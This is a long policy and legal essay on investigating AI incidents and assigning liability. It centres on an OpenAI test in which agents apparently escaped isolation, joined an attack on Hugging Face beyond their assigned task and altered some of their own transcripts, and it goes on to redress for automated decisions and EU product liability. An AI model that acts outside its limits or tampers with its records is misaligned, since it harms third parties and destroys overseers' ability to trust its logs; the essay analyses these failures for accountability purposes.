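Officials could handle early notices, even if most were false alarms, provided that the first notice was short and they investigated only a few. Suppose, to use invented figures, that developers send 400 notices a year and only four concern anything serious. If an official needs two hours to read each one, reading them all would take 800 hours, or about half of one person's working year. Fully investigating every notice, at 200 hours each, would take 80,000 hours a year, or about 50 people working full time, which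 is more than the 36 in the EU's model evaluation unit. Officials would also have to promise not to treat a notice as an admission of fault, because otherwise developers would teach their staff to overlook problems.

### The outside reviewers

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

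METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms of the review. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warning. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the review. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

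METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time, and it admits that this affected how it drafted and redacted the report. It stands by its conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. The reviewers also found that agents had made small changes to about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In other investigations too, an agent's own log may be unreliable unless the developer also keeps a copy where the agent cannot reach it.

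Because of these terms, the review doesn't answer the main management questions of why staff let the test continue after 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own report also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. According to The Decoder, METR had itself called for independent investigations of root causes. An invited review is still much better than none, but a public investigator should be able to choose the dates, question managers and publish without the developer's approval.

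### The state, federal and Senate inquiries

State officials were the first to act. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve all its records of the breach. On 24 August, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

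US senators from both parties wrote to OpenAI in September. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley asked the company 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that the agency plans to make executives testify.

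These inquiries were still open in early November. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported a further subpoena on 2 November, this one from Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier. The next day an article in Tech Policy Press also listed Montana and Florida among the states investigating. The subpoenas demand evidence and are not findings of wrongdoing.

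Unlike METR, these officials can compel answers, so they may find out who decided what in June and July. But none has the job of finding out why AI systems fail and telling other developers. The FTC is asking whether companies deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, and Hugging Face's loss may not fit that question well. OpenAI also has to answer overlapping demands from several offices, each of which may see only part of the record. The FTC reportedly plans to seek information from METR too, which could make developers more reluctant to invite reviewers whose files an enforcement agency might obtain.

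### Learning without blame in aviation

Aviation has a way to keep learning from mistakes separate from punishing them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly missed the hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

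The United States responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and others report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for a pilot who reports within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates to find the probable cause and recommend changes. Courts and other agencies decide who should pay or face punishment. Federal law bars using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, but claimants can use the facts its investigators collected.

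| | Review of the Hugging Face breach | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI | The board |
| Access to evidence | What OpenAI agreed to share | Power to compel it |
| Management decisions | Out of scope | In scope |
| Role of the company | Host, source of data, able to redact | Source of technical help, under the board's direction |
| Publication | After OpenAI's redactions | By the board |

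A confidential reporting system for AI would have suited the warning of 26 May. The team that saw the agents online could have sent a short account to a neutral body, which could have told other developers to check their own tests. Those developers had reason to check, since Anthropic and Meta both said within weeks of the breach that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

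The aviation model fits AI less well in other ways. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so removing a name from a report usually hides who made the mistake, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and competitors could easily guess which one was involved. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report hazards, since they may die in the next crash, a danger that a developer's staff rarely face. Crash investigators can take possession of the wreckage, but the records of an AI incident are on the developer's computers, and a routine clean-up may delete them.

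Immunity also needs limits. An engineer who misreads an alert should be able to say so without fear of punishment, but filing a report should not protect a manager who knew about a danger and restarted a test to meet a launch date. The facts published so far don't show which case is closer to what happened on 7 July, which is a strong reason to let enforcement agencies continue their work alongside any no-blame investigation.

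### "Rogue agents" and management decisions

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that describing the breach as the work of "rogue" agents, as many people have, helps OpenAI. The company's managers set the agents' goals, chose how tightly to confine them and decided to resume the tests. An investigator who begins by asking why the model misbehaved may accept the defence the company would want to offer, that the event was new and unforeseeable. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to speak of ordinary safeguard failures, for which companies are already accountable. They count 64 days between the first warning and the shutdown of the last model.

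OpenAI, however, describes the breach as a warning shot and says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". One of the outside investigators also called it a major warning shot in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence. On this view, the agents' behaviour is itself the important finding. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. If investigators treat the incident only as a security failure, they may recommend stronger security barriers without changing the training that taught agents to look for ways around them.

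Both sides are right about part of the chronology. The agents' behaviour helps to explain why the breach happened, but the tests were running on 10 July because people had decided to restart them three days earlier. "Rogue" is a poor word for an official report because it suggests that nobody was responsible. Investigators can avoid this by describing the agents' actions and the managers' decisions separately, with dates for each.

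The language has also probably not misled officials much so far. Marshall's announcement accuses OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight", and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* also blames the company. That statement has the opposite fault, since it says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which by the company's account never left internal testing.

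### Why candour is expensive

A developer that investigates itself honestly creates evidence for people who want to sue it. Claimants often try to show that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger. An engineer's warning memo or a public report that admits to missed signals can be very useful to them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect companies' lawyers to press for less candour, and call this the rational legal move.

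After the breach, OpenAI conceded in its report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That admission is useful to other developers, but any lawyer for a victim would also want to quote it. The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena defines the incident by reference to OpenAI's own blog post, so the company's disclosure helped set the scope of what the state could demand.

Suppose an honest memo raises a developer's chance of losing a $300 million lawsuit by ten percentage points, an average cost of $30 million. California's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million, and the developer pays it only if somebody finds out. Under these assumptions, a developer that cared only about money would not write the memo.

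Companies can reduce the danger by running an investigation through their lawyers. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside counsel. American courts often let a company keep such work confidential if it was done to prepare for litigation. This is proper, but it can keep the frankest analysis from the people who could learn most from it.

Silence has legal risks as well. VandeHei and Allen note that a developer can defend itself by arguing that it warned openly of the dangers and worked to reduce them. A jury may also punish a cover-up more severely than the original mistake. Openness helps a company most when it acted on its warnings, and much less when it wrote down the danger and carried on.

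The aviation rule is a reasonable compromise. A statute could bar claimants from using an official investigator's conclusions but leave the logs, messages and decisions open to them. Hugging Face could still prove what happened, and OpenAI's engineers could speak more freely about why it happened. Protecting a company's own internal analysis is harder to justify, because the company could shield any awkward fact from claimants by including it. The statute should also raise the penalty for concealment well above $1 million, because a small fine will not outweigh what a company saves by keeping quiet.

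### What whistleblowers add

All these duties depend on the developer admitting that an incident has happened. An employee can tell officials about one that the company missed, misjudged or decided not to report. Nguyen and colleagues say that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. A dismissal after a complaint doesn't prove retaliation, but it may discourage colleagues from raising concerns.

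SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

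California's whistleblower protection covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw test agents on the internet on 26 May might have been worried without believing either of these, and an engineer in another department might not have qualified at all. Other employment laws may protect such people, but few will want to risk their jobs when that protection is uncertain. Legislators who adopt an earlier reporting trigger should use the same trigger for whistleblowers, so that any employee or contractor who sees a system under test escape its limits can safely report it that day.

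## Contesting a decision made with AI

Many people harmed by AI never appear in an incident report, because the organisation that used it sees nothing unusual. It has refused somebody a benefit, a job or a loan, or a judge has sent somebody to prison. A person who thinks the decision was wrong usually has to get it changed alone, in six steps:

1. find out that AI played a part;
2. get the reasons;
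3. obtain the data behind them;
4. reach a human with the power to change the result;
5. appeal to someone outside the organisation;
6. get the harm repaired.

In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor (2025) use European and American examples to examine a similar process for seeking redress, and find obstacles throughout.

### Five cases and the technology behind them

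| Case | Technology | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin | COMPAS, a statistical score of the risk of reoffending | One man, sentenced to six years in prison | Sentence upheld in 2016, with limits on later use of the score |
| Houston teachers | A statistical model of pupils' test results | Teachers across a large school district | Settled in 2017; the district stopped dismissing teachers over scores they could not verify |
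| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–15 | Fixed rules for detecting unemployment benefit fraud | 40,195 fully automated fraud findings, 85% of them wrong | $20 million settlement in 2022 |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2016–19 | Simple averaging of income | A$1.76 billion claimed from about 433,000 people | Refunds, A$112 million in 2021, and another A$475 million agreed in 2025 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A risk model that learned from data | About 26,000 parents on early estimates, and more since | The government resigned in 2021; at least €30,000 for each family |

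COMPAS and the Houston model were conventional statistical models. Only the Dutch tax office used anything close to modern AI, and much of the damage there came from an ordinary legal rule under which parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork mistake.

MiDAS and Robodebt made the same error, which anyone could check by hand. In an invented example, a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully claims benefits for the other nine. The software divides $5,200 by 13 and assigns her $400 of earnings in every week, so she is accused of hiding $3,600 over the nine weeks she claimed. Robodebt averaged a year's income across two-week periods in the same way.

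A few payslips would have disproved such a debt, but Robodebt ran for more than three years before the government conceded in court that debts based only on averaging were unlawful. Its procedures for notice, evidence and appeal failed. Someone contesting a neural network's output depends on the same procedures and can't check the calculation by hand.

### Where people get stuck

People can't contest a system they don't know about. Pi and Proctor cite Pittsburgh, which began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017. The public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers. Michigan's unemployment agency sent fraud questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, gave them ten days to answer, and could treat silence as evidence of fraud.

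People contesting a decision may also struggle to get the reasons and data behind it, because the company that built the system often claims them as trade secrets. Houston's school district rated teachers on how much their pupils' results improved, using a model whose workings its developer, SAS, would not disclose. The district admitted that scores could be wrong, but said that correcting one teacher's score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's. In May 2017 a federal judge dismissed the teachers' other main claims but let their due process claim go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired. The two sides settled before any trial, although Pi and Proctor mistakenly write that the judge found a violation of the teachers' civil rights.

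Eric Loomis had more at stake than the teachers but was less successful in court. He had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the COMPAS software rated him a high risk. He could check his own answers and criminal record, but not how the software weighed them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this was enough for due process, partly because the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it also ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports must warn them that the method is secret and may rate minority offenders too high. The warnings are useful, but a judge who reads "high risk" can't easily forget it, and a defendant can't prove how much it affected the sentence.

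It can also be hard to find someone who can change the result. When customers accused the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits, one complained that "no appeal worked". New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination but criticised how the companies had dealt with customers. Dutch officials manually reviewed the applications that the risk model had flagged, but the model's output included no reason for the flag, so they didn't know what to look for.

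An outside appeal takes time and money that people who have just lost an income rarely have. Pi and Proctor favour an AI ombudsman, an independent official who settles disputes more cheaply than a court and tells regulators which complaints recur. A court can also be wrong. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years and changed its position only in 2019, so parents who had appealed correctly and on time still lost.

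Even people who successfully contest a decision often don't get full redress. In 2020 British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and returned to teachers' assessments, but this did not make up for the distress or the opportunities students had already lost. Australia refunded the money it had wrongly collected under a scheme that a royal commission linked to suicides. Its first A$112 million in compensation comes to about A$260 each when divided among all 433,000 people. Pi and Proctor add that people almost never get help with the psychological harm.

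### Rights in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

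The word "solely" seems to let a firm avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after seeing her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation of the score, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how the score was produced.

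In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data were used in the check and how. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or judge, who weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

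The European Commission has since proposed to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states left the change out.

The AI Act adds two rights. Under Article 85, anyone who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, although the authority doesn't have to change the decision that hurt them. Article 86 entitles a person to a clear explanation of a decision's main elements and of the part a listed high-risk system played in it. This right applies even if a human made the final choice, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR misses.

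Both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify sensitive uses as high-risk. An applicant who asks for an explanation today can cite Article 86, but the employer can reply that no hiring tool legally counts as high-risk yet. The text allows both readings. People who deal with public authorities may wait longest, because authorities with older high-risk systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

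### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but delayed it, and in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower one. The new law covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and public benefits. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI might delay the new law, but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

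Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an organisation to give notice before it uses software that will materially influence a decision. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then correct false data, but not a score or prediction, and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to override the decision, and must look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

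That is one of the best definitions of human review in any current law, but the organisation has to offer the review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Individuals cannot sue under the law; only the state attorney general can enforce it. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law also excludes fraud prevention, so an agency with a system like MiDAS might argue that it is exempt. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* complains more broadly that many of the industries most likely to use such software are exempt.

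Businesses think the law requires too much too soon. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the final rules will be issued shortly before the law takes effect. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the promise isn't binding.

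California's rules start on the same day.

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part the software must play | Decides alone, or supplies a score that in practice decides | Supplies output on which someone bases the decision | Materially influences the decision | Decides without real human involvement |
| Explanation | Yes, through Article 15 | Yes | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, on request |
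| Human review | Usually | No | If commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| Can the person sue? | Yes | Depends on national law | No | No |

One of California's exceptions covers tools that only assess whether an applicant can do a job, provided the tools work and don't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant may therefore get no human appeal unless somebody shows that the tool is faulty, even though an appeal might have revealed the fault.

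### Suing the vendor of a hiring tool

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software to screen applicants, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it isn't an employer and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during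 the relevant period. The judge did not find in either ruling that the software discriminated.

The agency theory matters because each employer sees only its own applicants, and only the vendor can see the pattern across all of them. A fair objection is that the theory could make a vendor liable for criteria an employer chose. Colorado's law addresses this by dividing fault for discrimination between the vendor and the employer according to what each did.

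### When the hearing must come first

The *Mathews* factors (the private interest, the risk of error, and the public cost of more procedure) can show whether a claimant should get a hearing before an agency acts. Suppose the agency that averaged the woman's wages wants to stop her current benefit of $350 a week. All the figures are invented.

She has no savings, so a wrongful cut-off could mean missed rent and perhaps eviction, which back payments won't undo. We can put that damage at $5,000. The risk of error is high because 40 of every 100 people the software flags have done nothing wrong. A short meeting where they could show their payslips would clear 35 of them. Each meeting costs $150, and the agency keeps paying everyone for three more weeks, including the 60 who aren't entitled to the money.

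| For every 100 people flagged | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damage avoided: 35 × $5,000 | $175,000 |
| Meetings: 100 × $150 | $15,000 |
| Payments to people not entitled: 60 × $1,050 | $63,000 |
| Total cost of hearing people first | $78,000 |

The hearing should come before the cut-off. If the claimants had savings and a mistaken cut-off did only $1,000 of damage, the benefit of holding the hearing first would fall to $35,000, and a prompt hearing afterwards could be enough. The benefit equals the cost when each mistake does about $2,200 of damage, though money alone should not decide when the hearing is held. The calculation also depends on the claimant knowing something the agency doesn't. A meeting helps much less if the dispute is about a medical scan that both sides already have.

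MiDAS and Robodebt were easier cases, because both agencies were mostly demanding money they had already paid out. Waiting a few weeks to hear the person's side would have done them almost no harm, whereas Michigan added penalties of up to four times the alleged overpayment and seized wages and tax refunds. An agency recovering an old debt should nearly always hold the hearing first.

### Do explanations of complex models mislead?

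Some computer scientists think a right to explanation gives people false comfort. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that a simple explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. A bank might tell an applicant that they were refused because of low income when the model's decision had depended mainly on their postcode. The applicant might then spend a year increasing their income and be refused again.

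This is a good argument against accepting a plausible story about what happened inside the model. It is weaker against the kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which anyone with access to the model can test. If the bank says that another €300 a month would have changed the result, a regulator can change that figure and run the model again. An explanation that passes this test is true, though it may be incomplete, since other changes might also have worked.

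An agency must justify its decision as well as describe its software. To stop a benefit lawfully, it needs evidence that the person earned too much. A high score from a model is not evidence of that, even if someone explains the score accurately. Rudin recommends using models simple enough to read when the stakes are high. That seems right for benefits and sentencing unless the complex model is much more accurate.

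Pi and Proctor cite research in which too much detail in an explanation confused people. They recommend testing whether an explanation helps people find errors and challenge decisions, instead of asking whether people trust it.

### Do human reviewers just approve the output?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Reviewers defer to the software or overrule it in the wrong cases. Worse, their presence makes a bad system look acceptable and gives the agency somebody to blame.

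Michigan's figures support Green. A state review also covered 22,589 fraud findings in which a person had played some part, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The error rate for the software alone was 85 per cent, about twice as high, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Human involvement probably helped, but almost 10,000 people were still falsely accused.

The best reply is that much of this was not review in Colorado's sense, which requires training, primary evidence and real authority. An agency can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. It could mix 100 files that it knows the software got wrong into their normal work. If they approve the software's decision in 80 of them, the agency shouldn't count the review as a safeguard, and should give reviewers more time or have them reach their own view before they see the output. If that doesn't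 help, Green's conclusion follows, and the agency should stop using the software for that decision.

### Errors that only show across a group

Even a perfect appeal covers only one person's case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hiring tool rejects 600 of 1,000 younger applicants and 750 of 1,000 equally qualified older ones. Bias has then caused 150 of the older applicants' rejections, and the other 600 would have been rejected anyway. Each rejected older applicant therefore has only a 20 per cent chance (150 in 750) of having been rejected because of bias. If each has to show that bias probably caused their own rejection, all 750 will lose their appeals.

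The pattern can be hard to see even when the rule is simple. iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, used software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Pi and Proctor observe that each rejection looked isolated. The pattern came to light after a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. Changing the date of birth can expose a fixed age limit, but not a model that slightly lowers older people's chances through dozens of other details.

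Finding such errors requires records of everyone's results and someone with the right to compare them. In the EU, approved organisations can sue on behalf of a group under the Representative Actions Directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act. But the directive protects consumers against traders, so it may not help a job applicant or a person on benefits. Regulators can demand the records, and Mobley may obtain them from Workday through his collective action.

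Winning individual appeals may not stop the error either. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative tribunal, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt never heard of the rulings. Robodebt continued for more than two and a half years after the first one. A law could prevent this. If an agency lost on a ground common to many cases, the law could require it to publish the ruling, stop using the method, and either appeal or reopen every decision it had made the same way.

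## Suing for damage under fault and product rules

A successful appeal can restore a benefit, but a person injured by AI usually needs money and may have to sue for it. They can claim that the defendant was careless, under negligence law, or that a product was unsafe, under product liability law.

A hypothetical patient in Germany asks her clinic's chatbot how much of a heart drug to take. The chatbot tells her to take ten times the right dose, and she follows the advice and spends a month in hospital. As in Tran's example, a firm in Southeast Asia built the chatbot on an American developer's model.

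### The elements of a claim

| Element | Negligence | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant had to take care to protect people like her | She need not prove one, because the law lists the businesses that are liable |
| Breach or defect | The defendant took less care than a reasonable firm would have | The product was less safe than the public may expect or the law requires |
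| Causation | Proper care would have prevented the injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Damage | A loss that national law recognises | Death, injury, damaged property or lost data |
| Defences | Mainly that she was careless too | A fixed list, plus her own carelessness |

Businesses seldom dispute that they owe their customers some care, but Air Canada came close when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had promised a traveller a discount that the airline then refused. A Canadian tribunal ruled for the traveller in 2024. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) thinks the decision could become a precedent for a duty of care over company chatbots. Courts are more cautious about duties to strangers, especially those who have lost only money.

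### The Hand formula

Most arguments in a negligence case are about breach. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand, deciding in 1947 whether the barge's owner was partly to blame, compared the burden of keeping someone on board with the probability and size of the loss. By his formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if

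cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of loss × size of the loss

Suppose, with invented figures, that $2 million of monitoring would cut the chance of a $500 million loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The monitoring would reduce the expected loss by 1 per cent of $500 million, or $5 million. That is more than the monitoring costs, so a developer that goes without it is careless.

The cost of monitoring should be compared with the loss it prevents. Monitoring cuts the expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, so it prevents $5 million of loss. Monitoring that cost $7 million and worked no better would not be worth buying, even though it would cost less than the original expected loss. Each further precaution needs its own calculation for the same reason. If spending another $2 million would cut the chance of harm only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, it would reduce the expected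 loss by $1 million, and the developer could reasonably refuse.

A developer's lawyers will object, often correctly, that nobody knew the chance was 2 per cent, but the court doesn't need that figure. Monitoring that costs $2 million pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $500 million loss by more than 0.4 percentage points, so the judge or jury only has to decide whether it would have done so. The developer's own risk assessments may be the best evidence.

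The formula also prevents some victims from recovering in negligence. A developer that buys the monitoring has taken reasonable care, so it isn't liable in negligence if the remaining 1 per cent chance of disaster happens. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care can't remove the danger to third parties. Strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

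### Why fault and causation are hard to prove

The patient has seen only one answer, and if she asks the chatbot again, it may give the correct dose, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey describe how this "black-box" problem has led some scholars to give up on AI liability and others to attempt piecemeal solutions. The problem matters less for proving breach than for proving causation. The patient can prove that the firm was careless by showing that nobody tested the chatbot on drug doses, which requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, but she may need to know a great deal about them to prove that a test would have prevented her injury.

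She also faces several businesses that can blame one another. The firm may blame the model, the developer may blame the firm's instructions to the model, and both may blame the clinic for letting patients see answers that no pharmacist had checked. If the firm has since updated the chatbot, the version that hurt her no longer exists unless somebody kept a copy.

Requiring each claimant to prove their own case would defeat the older job applicants whom a biased tool rejected, but it can also lead courts to compensate too many people. Suppose the firm skipped a test that would have caught 60 per cent of dangerous dose errors, and 100 patients were hurt. Each can show that the test would probably have saved them, so all 100 win, including the 40 it would not have helped. If the test would have caught only 40 per cent, all 100 lose, even though it would have saved 40 of them. Some courts avoid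 these all-or-nothing results by awarding damages for the lost chance of avoiding injury, mainly in medical cases.

Agents make the problem worse because they choose their own steps. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that familiar considerations still matter: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the assigned task. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents went well beyond their task, which helps OpenAI. But after three warnings, OpenAI would struggle to argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

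### What the new EU directive covers

Under product liability, claimants don't have to prove carelessness, and the EU has had such rules since 1985. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces those rules for products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. The preamble, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), adds that software includes AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or in the cloud, and that a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer.

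Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, even though the volunteers who wrote it are not. Software supplied in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial. A free model that a large company releases partly to attract business is harder to classify.

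The preamble also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The chatbot's firm could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad information. The patient has the better argument, because the software produced the answer for her by running, and the preamble recognises that software can cause damage through its execution. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

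Only people can claim, so companies such as Hugging Face cannot. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless someone uses the data for work.

Compensation under the directive covers lost income and medical costs, and national law decides whether it covers pain and suffering. The old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies. But people cannot claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so someone whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects gets nothing under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

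### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, or the law requires. A court considers the product's design, instructions, foreseeable use and cybersecurity, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after sale. A later, better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

Warnings alone don't make an unsafe product safe. A firm that sells a chatbot to clinics for questions about medicines can't escape liability by printing "may contain errors" under every answer. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children or people who aren't concentrating.

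The harder problem is deciding how safe people may expect a chatbot to be. If it gives one dangerous answer in 100,000 and pharmacists make the same mistake once in 20,000 prescriptions (both figures are invented), the firm will argue that its product is safer than a pharmacist. The patient will reply that no competent pharmacist would suggest ten times the dose. The directive doesn't say which comparison to make, so the courts will have to choose.

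### Disclosure and presumptions

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps her in two ways. First, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the chat record and a doctor's report, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. That might include test results, logs and update history. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read them. The judge can also require the firm to present technical material in an understandable form.

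The second is a set of rebuttable presumptions.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause such damage | Causation |
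| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

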